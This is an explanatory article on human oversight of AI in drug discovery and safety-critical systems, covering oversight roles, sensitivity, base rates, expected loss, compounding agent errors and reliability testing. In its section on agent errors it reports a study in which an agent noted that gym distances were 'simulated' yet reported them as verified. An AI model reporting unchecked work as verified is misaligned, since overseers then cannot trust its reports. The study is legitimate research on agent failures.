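# Human review of AI in drug discovery and safety-critical systems: when automated accuracy is not enough

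## What is human-in-the-loop review, and what is it meant to prevent?

In human-in-the-loop review, a person examines an AI system's output and must accept, change or reject it before it takes effect. The review is meant to keep a wrong output from doing harm, so the need for it depends on what a wrong output would do. Suppose two teams use an AI system that is right 93 percent of the time (an illustrative figure). A drug discovery team has it rank thousands of compounds so that the laboratory can test the most promising ones first. A hospital team has it approve a patient's medicine dose.

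In both the laboratory and the hospital, seven answers in a hundred are wrong. If the AI ranks a useless compound near the top in the laboratory, the team wastes a test on it, but the test exposes the mistake. Ranking a good compound near the bottom is worse, because the team may never test it or learn what it missed, but this mistake injures nobody. The ranking is useful if it leads the team to good compounds faster than they would have found them otherwise. Developers already use AI this way. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare and medicine*, a 2025 review, describes models that screen large chemical libraries, predict how strongly each compound will bind to its target and rank the candidates for testing. In the hospital, no such test comes between the answer and the patient, so an injury may be the first sign that a dose was wrong.

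The two teams differ in their *context of use*, meaning the specific question an output helps to answer and the part the output plays in the decision. The hospital's system is safety-critical, which means its failure can kill, injure or cause serious damage. Having a person check each dose is the obvious remedy, but how well it works depends on what that person can see and do, which the phrase "human in the loop" doesn't specify.

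### Gates, switches and periodic review

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the phrase "human in the loop" to several fields. In aviation, it meant a user who must prevent unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, it meant a person who authorises consequential actions, and in machine learning, a person whose responses help to train the model further. Somebody who labels training images is "in the loop" in the machine-learning sense, although nobody's treatment waits for the label. In *Humanwashing*, a title modelled on "greenwashing", Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) complain that writers now use the phrase to imply safety without examining what the person does. They also doubt that it fits the decision systems that dominate today. Their complaint is fair when the phrase is used alone, and writers can address it by saying exactly where in the process the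 person acts.

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes human-in-the-loop from human-on-the-loop review by the person's causal role. If the process cannot produce an effective output without the person, the person is in the loop and works as a gate. If the output takes effect by default and the person can prevent, change or override it, the person is on the loop and works as a switch. On a common scale of automation levels, a level-five computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves, while a level-six computer gives the human a limited time to veto before it goes ahead. The screen and the operator might be the same at both levels, but if the operator leaves the room, only the level-six system will act. A gate therefore protects a patient when the reviewer is absent, but not when the reviewer approves without looking, and waiting for approval can do harm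 when treatment is urgent.

One device can involve every form of oversight. Automated insulin delivery, a treatment for type 1 diabetes, joins a glucose sensor to an insulin pump through an algorithm that predicts where the patient's glucose is heading. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe who watches over it:

- Review in the loop: around meals the device recommends an extra dose, and the user accepts or overrides the recommendation.
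- Oversight on the loop: the device adjusts the background supply of insulin by itself, often while the user sleeps. The user or a parent follows the readings and alarms and can suspend the automation.
- Oversight of aggregate performance: clinicians look back over the stored records for patterns, such as glucose that repeatedly runs high after meals, and change the settings.

Aggregate oversight goes by several names. Gaube and colleagues call it systemic, Baum and Laux treat it as a delayed form of oversight on the loop, and Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, put the person "over the loop". It comes too late for the individual case. A clinician who finds a pattern in last month's doses can use it to improve next month's, but cannot change those the pump has already delivered. Baum and Laux draw the boundary by whether the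 person can act before the output takes effect, however long the delay. If a laboratory holds back a whole batch of results until somebody has reviewed them, that person can still stop any one of them.

### When oversight is effective

*Keeping an Eye on AI* came out of a 2025 seminar for researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science. It defines human oversight as something people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task to an adequate level. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. The group considers oversight effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough by itself.

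The group describes three levels of ambition. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the edge of its competence. Error detection is harder because the reviewer has to recognise a wrong output that may look like all the others. The most demanding is what the group calls synergy, in which the reviewer corrects the wrong outputs and leaves the right ones alone, so that person and system together do better than either would separately. This is hard because a reviewer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one.

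Each level has preconditions. The relevant information must reach the reviewer, who must notice it and read it correctly. The reviewer also needs the authority and skill to act, and some action must be feasible in the time available. A pharmacist who sees a proposed dose and an "approve" button, but not the patient's weight or kidney function, does not meet the first condition, however diligent they are. The Dagstuhl group applied its framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Those exercises expose gaps in an oversight plan, but they did not measure whether harm decreased.

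Baum and Laux, who both helped write the Dagstuhl paper, define oversight more strictly in their own paper. They argue that someone who must click "approve" on every case and does so without judgment is in the loop but is not an overseer. They reserve the word "oversight" for the corrective role on the loop, because a person whose action the process needs is part of that process. The two roles are hard to separate in radiology, where the specialist who uses an AI tool to write a report is often the only person placed to notice the tool's mistakes. Under the Dagstuhl framework, that radiologist is both user and overseer. Baum and Laux allow the combination but warn that it invites *automation bias*, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and they recommend that someone structurally independent and further removed from the work also watch. The disagreement is partly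 about words, but under either definition, a hospital that relies on the radiologist for the first check needs someone else to find out how well the radiologist is checking.

Independence matters for the individual judgment too. Baum and Laux ask whether the reviewer could in principle have reached the same judgment by other means. A radiologist who reads the mammogram and weighs the patient's history can do so. An intensive-care clinician who has learned over years to recognize danger through an early-warning system's alerts may not be able to, and will then tend to miss what the system misses. An *independent check* is one whose errors have different causes from the errors it looks for. Regulators used this idea to assess medicines long before AI. At the European Medicines Agency (EMA), two committee members from different countries, each with a separate team, evaluate each new medicine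 independently.

### How to describe a system's errors

Judging whether oversight reduces harm requires counting errors, and the success rate alone is a poor way to do that. Suppose a system sorts compounds into toxic and safe. Its *success rate* is the share of all its outputs that are right, and its *error rate* is the share that are wrong, so a 93 percent success rate means a 7 percent error rate. Both rates combine two kinds of mistake, passing a toxic compound as safe and rejecting a safe one as toxic, even though they differ greatly in seriousness.

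Two further measures distinguish them. *Sensitivity* is the share of truly toxic compounds that the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of truly safe ones that it clears. A cautious designer can usually raise sensitivity by having the system flag compounds on weaker evidence, but this lowers specificity because the system also flags more safe compounds.

A chemist looking at one flagged compound wants to know how likely it is to be toxic. This probability is the *predictive value* of the flag. When the system clears a compound, the predictive value is the probability that the compound is safe. Predictive value depends on the *base rate*, which is how common toxic compounds are among those the system examines. When toxic compounds are rare, most flags may be false alarms even if sensitivity and specificity are both high. A system that labelled every compound safe would then have a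 high success rate but find no toxic compounds. Predictive value also changes when a system moves to a setting with a different base rate, even if the software is unchanged.

All these measures work only if somebody can establish the right answer. A laboratory test may settle whether a toxicity prediction is correct, but two competent doctors may disagree about what a summary of a patient's notes should have contained. The measures also don't determine how few errors are few enough because, as Baum and Laux point out, there is no ground truth for "safe enough".

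Engineers also distinguish two kinds of check, verification and validation. *Verification* means checking that the output was produced correctly, for example that the program read the right weight, used the right units and applied the formula as specified. *Validation* means checking that the system serves its purpose. A dosing program might correctly apply an adult formula to a six-year-old. Every step would pass verification, and the child would still get the wrong dose. A reviewer who repeats the arithmetic is verifying, and this will not show her that the formula does not suit the patients on her ward. Discovering that takes evidence about outcomes across many patients, so it falls mostly to whoever oversees aggregate performance.

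### The path of a medicine

A medicine starts with a target, usually a molecule in the body that plays a part in a disease. Researchers search for compounds that act on the target and then improve the best of them. EMA reports that researchers investigate tens of thousands of substances a year, but only a small number ever look promising enough to test in patients. Laboratory and animal tests come next, to answer basic questions about safety, according to *The Drug Development Process*, a guide from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Trials in people follow, and most candidates fail there. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development* reports that between 2011 and 2020 only 7.9 percent of candidates in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, went on to approval. Regulators then examine the evidence. In the European Union, EMA judges whether the benefits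 outweigh the risks for the intended patients, and the European Commission takes the binding decision. EMA puts research and development at roughly 8 to 15 years and its own evaluation at about one. The manufacturer makes the approved medicine under *good manufacturing practice* (GMP), the binding quality rules for production. Regulators monitor the medicine for as long as it is in use, because its safety is not fully known at approval.

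AI is used along most of this path. *Artificial Intelligence Across the Drug Development Lifecycle*, another review, describes systems that narrow the early search, improve safety predictions before human trials, help assemble groups of trial participants and monitor trials in progress. The later an output is used, the fewer tests remain to expose an error in it. If a system ranks compounds too optimistically, laboratory tests, animal studies and trials can still reveal the mistake. When a system overlooks a warning in the side-effect reports of a medicine already on sale, almost no later checks remain, and patients are already taking the medicine. Wrong rejections are an exception, because a compound that the developer drops at the start gets no further tests that could reveal the mistake.

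### The jobs of a reviewer

The hospital that places a pharmacist in front of its dosing system may want several different things from her. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, set out nine roles that a person in an automated decision might fill, and they urge policymakers to settle which of them they want before they write a rule. In the pharmacist's case the main ones look like this:

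- Catching errors. The proposed dose is ten times too high because of a misplaced decimal point.
- Supplying missing context. The dose would suit most patients, but this one's kidneys began to fail overnight and the record does not show it yet.
- Taking responsibility. Her signature gives the patient and the hospital a person who must answer for the decision.
- Stopping the process. After the third strange dose of the morning, she takes the system out of service and the ward goes back to working by hand.

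Some of the other roles have little to do with accuracy. A person can give the patient reasons for a decision, which may make it easier to accept. *Humans in the Loop* also describes a role in which having a human present protects the dignity of the people affected.

A reviewer can do one of these jobs well and still fail at the others. A pharmacist who compares every dose with the standard range will catch a misplaced decimal but approve the dose for the patient with kidney failure, because it lies within that range. A colleague who knows all the patients on the ward may spot the kidney failure but miss a plausible arithmetic error. Either of them may judge single doses well and still not notice that the system has been getting worse for weeks, because each bad dose looks like an isolated case. A reviewer who does notice can stop the system only if the hospital has given her the authority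 to do so.

Responsibility is the easiest job to assign, and to assign badly, because a reviewer can sign off without any of these abilities. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a reviewer who handles about three hundred proposals a day from a loan-servicing system. They argue that her approvals do not shift accountability away from the company that deployed the system. They call her a "moral crumple zone", a term from earlier research for a person who absorbs the blame for a failure without having had the information or the power to prevent it. They present this as their own position and note that no court has yet divided responsibility in such a case. Adding reviewers does not necessarily help. The Dagstuhl group's hiring example had two formally designated overseers, and the group found a risk that neither would take responsibility because each could assume the other had checked.

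## Why can a 93 percent success rate be too low?

A system that is right 93 percent of the time makes 7 errors in a hundred outputs and 70,000 in a million. A chemist can recheck a hundred outputs but not a million. Volume matters in smaller workloads too. If 7 percent of proposals were wrong, a loan reviewer who handles 300 a day would have to find about 21 errors among 279 correct proposals. If the company doubled the volume, she would have to find about 42 in the same working hours.

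Even at low volume, a 93 percent success rate may be too low if the system has to detect something rare, if a task needs many correct steps in a row, if one kind of error is far more serious than another, or if the errors mostly affect one group.

### Rare conditions and false alarms

Suppose a laboratory screens 10,000 compounds, 1 percent of them toxic, with a model whose sensitivity and specificity are both 93 percent. The model flags 93 of the 100 toxic compounds and misses 7. It also flags 693 of the 9,900 safe ones. Only 93 of the 786 flagged compounds, about 12 percent, are therefore toxic. About 99.9 percent of the compounds it clears are safe.

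Now suppose that 20 percent are toxic, perhaps because the chemists are working with a family of compounds already known to cause trouble. The table compares the same model's results in the two cases:

| Of 10,000 compounds | 1 percent toxic | 20 percent toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic and flagged | 93 | 1,860 |
| Toxic but cleared | 7 | 140 |
| Safe but flagged | 693 | 560 |
| Safe and cleared | 9,207 | 7,440 |
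| Chance that a flag is right | 11.8% | 76.9% |
| Chance that a clearance is right | 99.9% | 98.2% |
| Overall success rate | 93% | 93% |

Flags have become much more trustworthy and clearances less so. About one cleared compound in 1,300 was toxic before, and now it is one in 54. For a base rate *p*, the two predictive values are:

Chance that a flag is right = sensitivity × *p* ÷ [sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)]

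Chance that a clearance is right = specificity × (1 − *p*) ÷ [specificity × (1 − *p*) + (1 − sensitivity) × *p*]

A flag multiplies the odds of toxicity by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which statisticians call the positive likelihood ratio. Here it is 93 ÷ 7, or about 13, so odds of 1 to 99 become roughly 13 to 99. A 2025 meta-analysis, *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, found ratios of about 6 to 10 for such algorithms. In the general population, about one person in 10,000 dies by suicide each year, so at those ratios a warning of suicide would be right at most 0.1 percent of the time. Among patients leaving hospital after treatment for self-harm, about 16 percent harm themselves again within a year, so a warning that they will would be right 53 to 66 percent of the time.

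Toxicologists face the same problem. In *QSAR modelling of a large imbalanced aryl hydrocarbon activation dataset*, Klimenko, Rosenberg and colleagues (2019) used QSAR models, which predict a substance's activity from its chemical structure, to identify substances that activate a receptor involved in the toxic effects of some chemicals. One model had a sensitivity of 89.1 percent and a specificity of 91.3 percent. Among roughly 119,000 test substances, it correctly flagged 57 activators and wrongly flagged 10,412 other substances. Because activators were so rare, only about one flag in 184 was right. The researchers calculated that 9.4 percent of the model's flags would be right if 1 percent of substances were activators, and 50.8 percent if 10 percent were. Another model, trained on harder negative examples, had a specificity of 97.1 percent and raised 3,475 false alarms, about a third as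 many.

A weak model can also look accurate when the thing it is meant to find is rare. In *Continuous Inhibition-Zone Modeling and Binary Classification for Pseudomonas aeruginosa Hit Prioritization*, Kashyap, Konwar and colleagues (2026) tested a model that predicts which compounds stop the growth of a bacterium common in hospital infections. Of 1,130 test compounds, 87 were active. The model found 39 of these and missed the other 48, more than half. It also wrongly labeled 24 inactive compounds as active. That works out to a success rate of 93.6 percent, but Kashyap and colleagues point out that a program that called every compound inactive would have scored over 92 percent.

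For the same reason, success rates from different test sets are hard to compare. *Mind your prevalence!* (Guesné, Hanser and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can get worse at recognising both positives and negatives while its overall accuracy rises, because the mix of cases has changed. For example, a model with 95 percent sensitivity and 80 percent specificity scores 87.5 percent on a test set that is half positive. A model with 94 percent sensitivity and 78 percent specificity is worse on both counts but scores 92.4 percent on a test set that is nine-tenths positive. *Balanced accuracy*, the average of sensitivity and specificity, does not depend on the mix. By that measure, the antibacterial model scores 71 percent, and the program that calls everything inactive scores 50 percent.

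### Errors over a chain of steps

Many AI systems now work as *agents*, which carry out tasks of many steps by themselves. An agent might find the relevant studies, extract the figures, convert the units, run a calculation and write up the result. If every step must be right, each is right 93 percent of the time and the errors are independent, the chance of getting the whole task right is 0.93 raised to the power of the number of steps. That is about 70 percent for 5 steps, 48 percent for 10 and 23 percent for 20.

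*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) calculates how long a task can be for a given success rate. If *p* is the success rate per step and *s* is the target for the whole task, the task can be about ln(*s*) ÷ ln(*p*) steps long. At 93 percent per step, the chance of a fully correct task drops below one half at the tenth step. At 99 percent this happens at the 69th step, and at 99.9 percent at the 693rd. Small gains per step therefore matter far more than they seem to on a short test. A 20-step task that must be right 93 percent of the time needs about 99.6 percent at each step.

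This formula assumes that the success rate stays constant and that the system never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested language models on a deliberately easy task. Each model was given a list of words paired with numbers, and at each turn it had to look up a word and add its number to a running total. Most of the models were almost perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model in this experiment had a correct record in fewer than half of its runs. The researchers then planted errors in the record of earlier turns and found that the more errors it held, the worse the models did. Larger models had the same weakness, but "thinking" models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, largely avoided it. For a system with this weakness, a 93 percent rate measured on first steps overstates how well it will do on a long task.

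Errors can also be correlated because some cases are harder than others. Imagine that 7 percent of patient records are illegible, and that a system gets every step wrong on those records and every step right on the rest. It then gets each step right 93 percent of the time and completes 93 percent of its tasks correctly, however many steps they have. This correlation makes complete success more common than the formula predicts, but it makes failures harder to repair, because the later steps go wrong on the same records.

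*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on agents, calls independent compounding a useful null model, a baseline for comparison rather than an established law. It cites an experiment in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs that went badly off course and rarely recovered. An average success rate per step would give little warning of those runs.

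Correcting errors along the way makes a long task much more likely to succeed. If a check catches and repairs 80 percent of the errors at each step, the error rate falls from 7 percent to 1.4 percent per step, and the chance of completing 20 steps rises from 23 to 75 percent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) takes this approach much further by splitting a task into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors at each one. Someone must specify those steps in advance, and the paper leaves open how a system could find a good division by itself.

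Agents often fail to notice their own errors. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, examined 95 failed runs by groups of cooperating agents. In 72 percent of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those runs no agent acted on it. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31 percent of the runs, but no response fully removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new plan but kept the false belief that had undermined the old one. A language model annotated the runs. Because the sample contains only failures, the study cannot show how often agents recover. It does show that agents can respond to a warning without repairing the error, so the 80 percent in the calculation above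 has to refer to repairs.

### When one error costs more than another

A success rate counts all errors alike, whereas *expected loss* weights each kind by how likely it is and how much it costs. For a toxicity model, the expected loss per compound is:

*p* × (1 − sensitivity) × cost of a miss + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose that missing a fatal side effect is as bad as 10,000 wasted assays, where a wasted assay is a laboratory test on a compound that turns out to be safe. The figure is invented, and people will disagree about how to weigh a death against wasted tests, but only the ratio matters for the comparison. The table applies this ratio to the 10,000 compounds of which 1 percent are toxic, assuming that the assay is always right. In the last column, a miss is only as bad as 20 wasted assays, as it might be if a later study were sure to identify the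 toxic compound before anyone took it.

| Policy | Success rate | Loss if a miss costs 10,000 assays | Loss if a miss costs 20 assays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear every compound | 99% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| Use the model with 93% sensitivity and specificity | 93% | 70,693 | 833 |
| Use a cautious model with 99% sensitivity and 90% specificity | 90.1% | 10,990 | 1,010 |
| Send every compound to the assay | 1% | 9,900 | 9,900 |

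When a miss costs as much as 10,000 assays, the policy with the highest success rate does the most damage and the one with the lowest does the least. An assay is worthwhile when the chance that the compound is toxic, multiplied by the cost of missing it, exceeds the chance that it is safe, multiplied by the cost of the assay. Here, the threshold is about a 1 in 10,000 chance of toxicity. Compounds cleared by the 93 percent model still have about a 1 in 1,300 chance of being toxic, so the model saves the laboratory nothing because it should test them anyway. When a miss costs only as much as 20 assays, the threshold rises to 1 in 21. The laboratory can then skip testing the cleared compounds, and the 93 percent model is the best choice of the four.

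In the opinion column *Building Robust AI Systems For Drug Discovery Requires Epistemic Humility*, Rao (2025) argues that even 99 percent accuracy is a problem if the remaining 1 percent could cause a two-billion-dollar trial failure or harm patients. The dollar figure is illustrative. The argument is right about errors that reach the trial, but most wrong predictions made early in drug discovery never get that far. The formula should therefore use the cost of the failed trial multiplied by the chance that no later check catches the error. For a system that acts directly on a patient, that chance may be close to one, so standards for safety-critical equipment set failure rates far below 7 percent.

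### What an average hides

Suppose a diagnostic system is right for 93 percent of 10,000 patients, and 500 of the 10,000 have a rare form of the disease. If the system is right for only half of those 500, it makes 250 errors among them and 450 among the other 9,500, for whom it is right 95.3 percent of the time. A respectable average can therefore hide a 50 percent error rate for one patient in twenty. Poor performance in a smaller group is even easier to overlook. If a group made up 1 percent of patients, a fall in its success rate from 93 to 50 percent would lower the overall rate only to 92.6 percent.

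Oakden-Rayner and Carneiro (2019) named this problem *hidden stratification* in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. The term means that the data contain unidentified subsets, and the model may do badly on some of them. They found differences in performance of up to 20 percent on clinically important subsets. The affected subsets tended to be rare, to have poor labels or subtle visual signs, or to contain misleading cues that usually accompany the disease but do not cause it.

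Breaking the success rate down by group helps, but accuracy within a group can also mislead. *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) reports that on a group of images showing support devices, a model had an accuracy of 91 percent but a sensitivity of about 15 percent. Among men with a high body-mass index, accuracy was 89 percent and sensitivity was about 10 percent, plus or minus ten points. Small groups also give imprecise results. If a system is right in 10 of 20 cases, its true success rate could plausibly be from 27 to 73 percent.

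A test doesn't measure accuracy on groups it leaves out. This matters in drug discovery because chemists often look for compounds unlike those they already know. *Evaluating Machine Learning Models for Molecular Property Prediction* (Fooladi, Vu and colleagues, 2025) compared 14 models on eight sets of drug data, using ten methods to choose which compounds to hold back for testing. Researchers often hold back compounds whose core structure, or scaffold, does not appear in the training data. The models performed almost as well on these as on randomly chosen compounds. They did worst when the researchers held back whole groups of chemically similar compounds.

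Scores on familiar compounds were also a poor guide to which model would do best on those held-back groups. The correlation was about 0.4, compared with about 0.9 for new scaffolds, on a scale where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. A developer who picks the model with the best score on familiar compounds may pick the wrong one for unfamiliar compounds.

A model can also give the right answer on familiar inputs for the wrong reason. *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics* (2025) tested four models that predict how a protein and a smaller molecule fit together. All four correctly placed the molecule ATP in its usual site on a well-studied protein. The researchers then replaced every amino acid lining that site with glycine, the smallest one, which removed the main contacts that hold ATP in place. All four models still predicted essentially the same binding,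 apart from small shifts in position. A test on known, unaltered proteins would have counted the original predictions as successes and missed this weakness.

### When 93 percent is enough

A success rate of 93 percent is enough when errors do little harm, when people can undo them, or when a later test is certain to catch them. The antibacterial model misses more than half of the active compounds, but it could still be useful to a laboratory that can test only 63. Of the 63 compounds it selected, 39 were active, compared with about five expected in a random selection of the same size. Laboratory tests would expose the 24 inactive ones. However, Kashyap and colleagues worked with compounds whose activity was already known, and they say nobody has yet established whether such a model saves work on new ones.

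An early screen can be useful even when most of the compounds it selects are false positives. *AI-driven virtual screening platform identifies novel NSUN2 inhibitor candidates* (2026) describes a search for possible cancer drugs in which a model was tested on 200,000 compounds. The model found about 71 percent of the active compounds, but 96.6 percent of those it predicted to be active were not. The researchers relied on further filters to remove these false positives.

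The later test has to catch enough of the toxic compounds that the model clears. When 20 percent of the compounds are toxic, the 93 percent model clears 140 toxic ones. A later test that catches 95 percent of toxic compounds would let 7 of these through, or more if it tends to miss the same compounds as the model.

A rate of 93 percent can also be acceptable where errors are serious, if the alternative is worse. If doctors without the system would reach the right diagnosis in 85 percent of the same cases, refusing to use the system may harm more patients than using it. Regulators have authorised some medical devices with accuracy below 93 percent. The comparison should use expected loss as well as success rates. Doctors may make more errors than the system but do less harm, if their errors send healthy patients for a second test while the system's errors send stroke patients home.

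### Questions to ask about an accuracy figure

- What counts as one success? It may be a single answer, one step or a completed task. A rate of 93 percent per step and a rate of 93 percent per 20-step task describe very different systems.
- What would a trivial method score on the same cases? *Position: AI for Drug Discovery Models Often Do Not Learn as Expected* (2026) recommends comparing models with baselines that deliberately ignore the relevant biology or chemistry. If such a baseline does nearly as well, the model may have learned only the quirks of the data.
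- How many of the errors are misses, how many are false alarms, and what does each cost?
- How common was the condition in the test, and how common is it where people will use the system?
- Which cases did the system decline to judge? The receptor model with 89.1 percent sensitivity gave a usable prediction for only 64 of the 93 activators in its test. It found 57 of them, which is 61 percent of all 93.
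- How did the developers choose the test cases? *Validation Strategy Dominates Model Choice in Chronological QSAR Evaluation* (2026) states in its title that this choice can matter more than which model they use.
- How well does the system do for the smallest groups and the least familiar inputs, and how many such cases did the test include?
- What happens after a wrong output, who would notice it, and could they still prevent the harm?
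- What would people do without the system, and how often would they be wrong?

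## How reliable must a safety-critical system be, and can testing prove it?

Engineers have to set safety limits even though there may be no ground truth for "safe enough", and several industries have set numerical ones. The strictest limits are far too strict for anyone to show that a system meets them by running it and counting its errors.

### Limits for airliners, industrial plants and sterile medicines

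The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates civil aircraft in the United States. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance on the systems of large airliners, ties the acceptable probability of a failure to the harm it would do:

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, at most about |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort for passengers | 1 in 1,000 |
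| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The one-in-a-billion figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and roughly estimated that a tenth of them came from faults in aircraft systems. They therefore wanted Concorde to have fewer than one such accident per 10 million hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had at most 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the limit, or one per billion hours. The one-in-a-billion limit applies to each failure condition, not to the whole aircraft. If 1,000 airliners each flew 3,000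 hours a year for 30 years, a failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 9 percent chance of ever occurring in the fleet.

To satisfy the FAA, a manufacturer must meet the number and also show that no single failure can cause a catastrophe. A calculation showing that a failure is unlikely is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

For electronic safety systems in industry, the international standard IEC 61508 defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). It uses one scale for systems that rarely have to act, such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, and another for systems that act often or continuously:

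| Level | Dangerous failures each time the system is needed | Dangerous failures per hour of frequent or continuous use |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

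When safety depends on a person responding to an alarm, Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) treats that person as part of the safety system and assigns them a failure rate. It typically assumes that an operator in a well-designed system fails to act correctly once in every 10 times action is needed, or once in 100 at best. The guidance is old and concerns alarms, so it only roughly indicates how well people review AI outputs. If reviewers failed at the same rates, they would cut a 7 percent error rate to 0.7 percent, or to 0.07 percent at best.

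For injectable medicines, the limit applies to each container. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the sterilisation of the medicinal product* (2019) defines sterility by a *sterility assurance level* of one in a million, meaning that at most one sterilised item in a million still contains living microbes. Manufacturers can calculate this level reliably when they sterilise the product in its final container. Most biological medicines are too delicate for that, so their makers filter the liquid and fill the containers under sterile conditions. Accidental contamination during this process does not follow a predictable formula.

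### Why these limits are not accuracy figures

Machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent accuracy, but engineers want an error rate of one in a billion in a safety-critical system, according to George Pappas, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, quoted in *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings* (Frueh, 2025). Pappas chaired the committee that wrote *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) for the National Academies, which advise the US government on science.

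Taken at face value, that is a gap of 30 to 50 million times. But an accuracy figure counts right answers per output, while the aviation limit counts one kind of catastrophe per hour. Converting one into the other takes two more numbers:

Dangerous failures per hour = outputs per hour × error rate × chance that an error causes a dangerous failure

Suppose a car's camera system classifies ten images a second and gets 97 percent of them right, which means it makes 1,080 errors an hour. Nearly all are harmless, because the road is empty or the next image corrects the mistake. For collisions to happen only once in a billion hours, no more than about one in a trillion of these errors could cause one. Errors also come in runs. When a low sun dazzles the camera, the system may misread fifty images in a row, so the next image can't be relied on to correct a mistake.

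A rate per demand is closer to an accuracy figure, but it covers only the occasions when the system has to act. For a detector, it corresponds to the share of real dangers missed, or 1 − sensitivity. A detector that misses 7 percent of dangerous pressure rises falls within the numerical range for SIL 1, although the standard also sets requirements for design and maintenance. Such a detector will miss a rise about once in 143 years if the pressure rises dangerously once every ten years, but about once every 14 hours if it rises dangerously every hour.

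A rate per item depends on the base rate, as the toxicity model's clearances did. If one vial in 100 arrives contaminated, an inspection system that misses 7 percent of the contaminated vials lets through about 700 times as many as the limit allows. If the manufacturing process contaminates only one vial in a million, the product meets the limit without inspection.

Frueh reports that Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist on the committee, said machine learning researchers have generally focused on average accuracy, whereas safety engineers worry about the worst case, particularly where a system could hit a pedestrian or a worker. As with the rare form of a disease, a good average can hide a situation in which the system always fails, such as a wheelchair user crossing in front of a low sun. No test can include every possible input, so engineers also have to specify the conditions within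 which they will look for the worst case.

### What a test can show

Suppose a system gets 930 of 1,000 randomly chosen cases right. The usual 95 percent confidence interval is:

0.93 ± 1.96 × √(0.93 × 0.07 ÷ 1,000), or 93 percent plus or minus about 1.6 points

The true success rate could therefore plausibly be from 91.4 to 94.6 percent. With 10,000 cases, the margin of error shrinks to half a percentage point. That is precise enough for most decisions about a system whose errors are common, but a team also needs to know about errors so rare that none has appeared.

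Suppose, then, that a system makes no errors in *n* independent cases. If its true error rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, which gives *p* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. After 3,000 faultless cases, the upper bound on the error rate is about 0.1 percent. The last column of this table assumes that people can establish the right answer in 300 cases a day:

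| Error rate to show | Faultless cases needed | Time at 300 cases a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 7 percent | 42 | About an hour |
| Below 1 percent | 299 | 1 day |
| Below 0.1 percent | 2,995 | 10 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 3 million | 27 years |
| Below 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 27,000 years |

Testing can therefore support a claim of 99 or 99.9 percent reliability. A laboratory or hospital that needs no more than that has little excuse for skipping the test.

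The rule also works for a single kind of error. If none of the 70 errors in the test of 1,000 would have seriously harmed a patient, the rate of seriously harmful errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000.

Good systems often fail a test that allows no errors. A system with a true error rate of 0.05 percent, half the rate the team wants to rule out, has only about a 22 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without an error. To have a 90 percent chance of passing, it needs a true rate of about 0.0035 percent. After a single error, the upper bound on the error rate rises from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the team needs some 4,700 cases to make the same claim. The team should not keep testing new versions until one passes, because a version can pass by luck. If every version had a true error rate of 0.1 percent, each would have a 5 percent chance of passing, and the chance that at least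 one of 14 versions passed would be about half.

All these figures assume that the test cases are independent, that they resemble the cases in real use and that the testers recognise every error. Three thousand scans from 100 patients are not 3,000 independent cases. If the testers notice only half the errors, the upper bound doubles.

### Why testing cannot reach one in a billion

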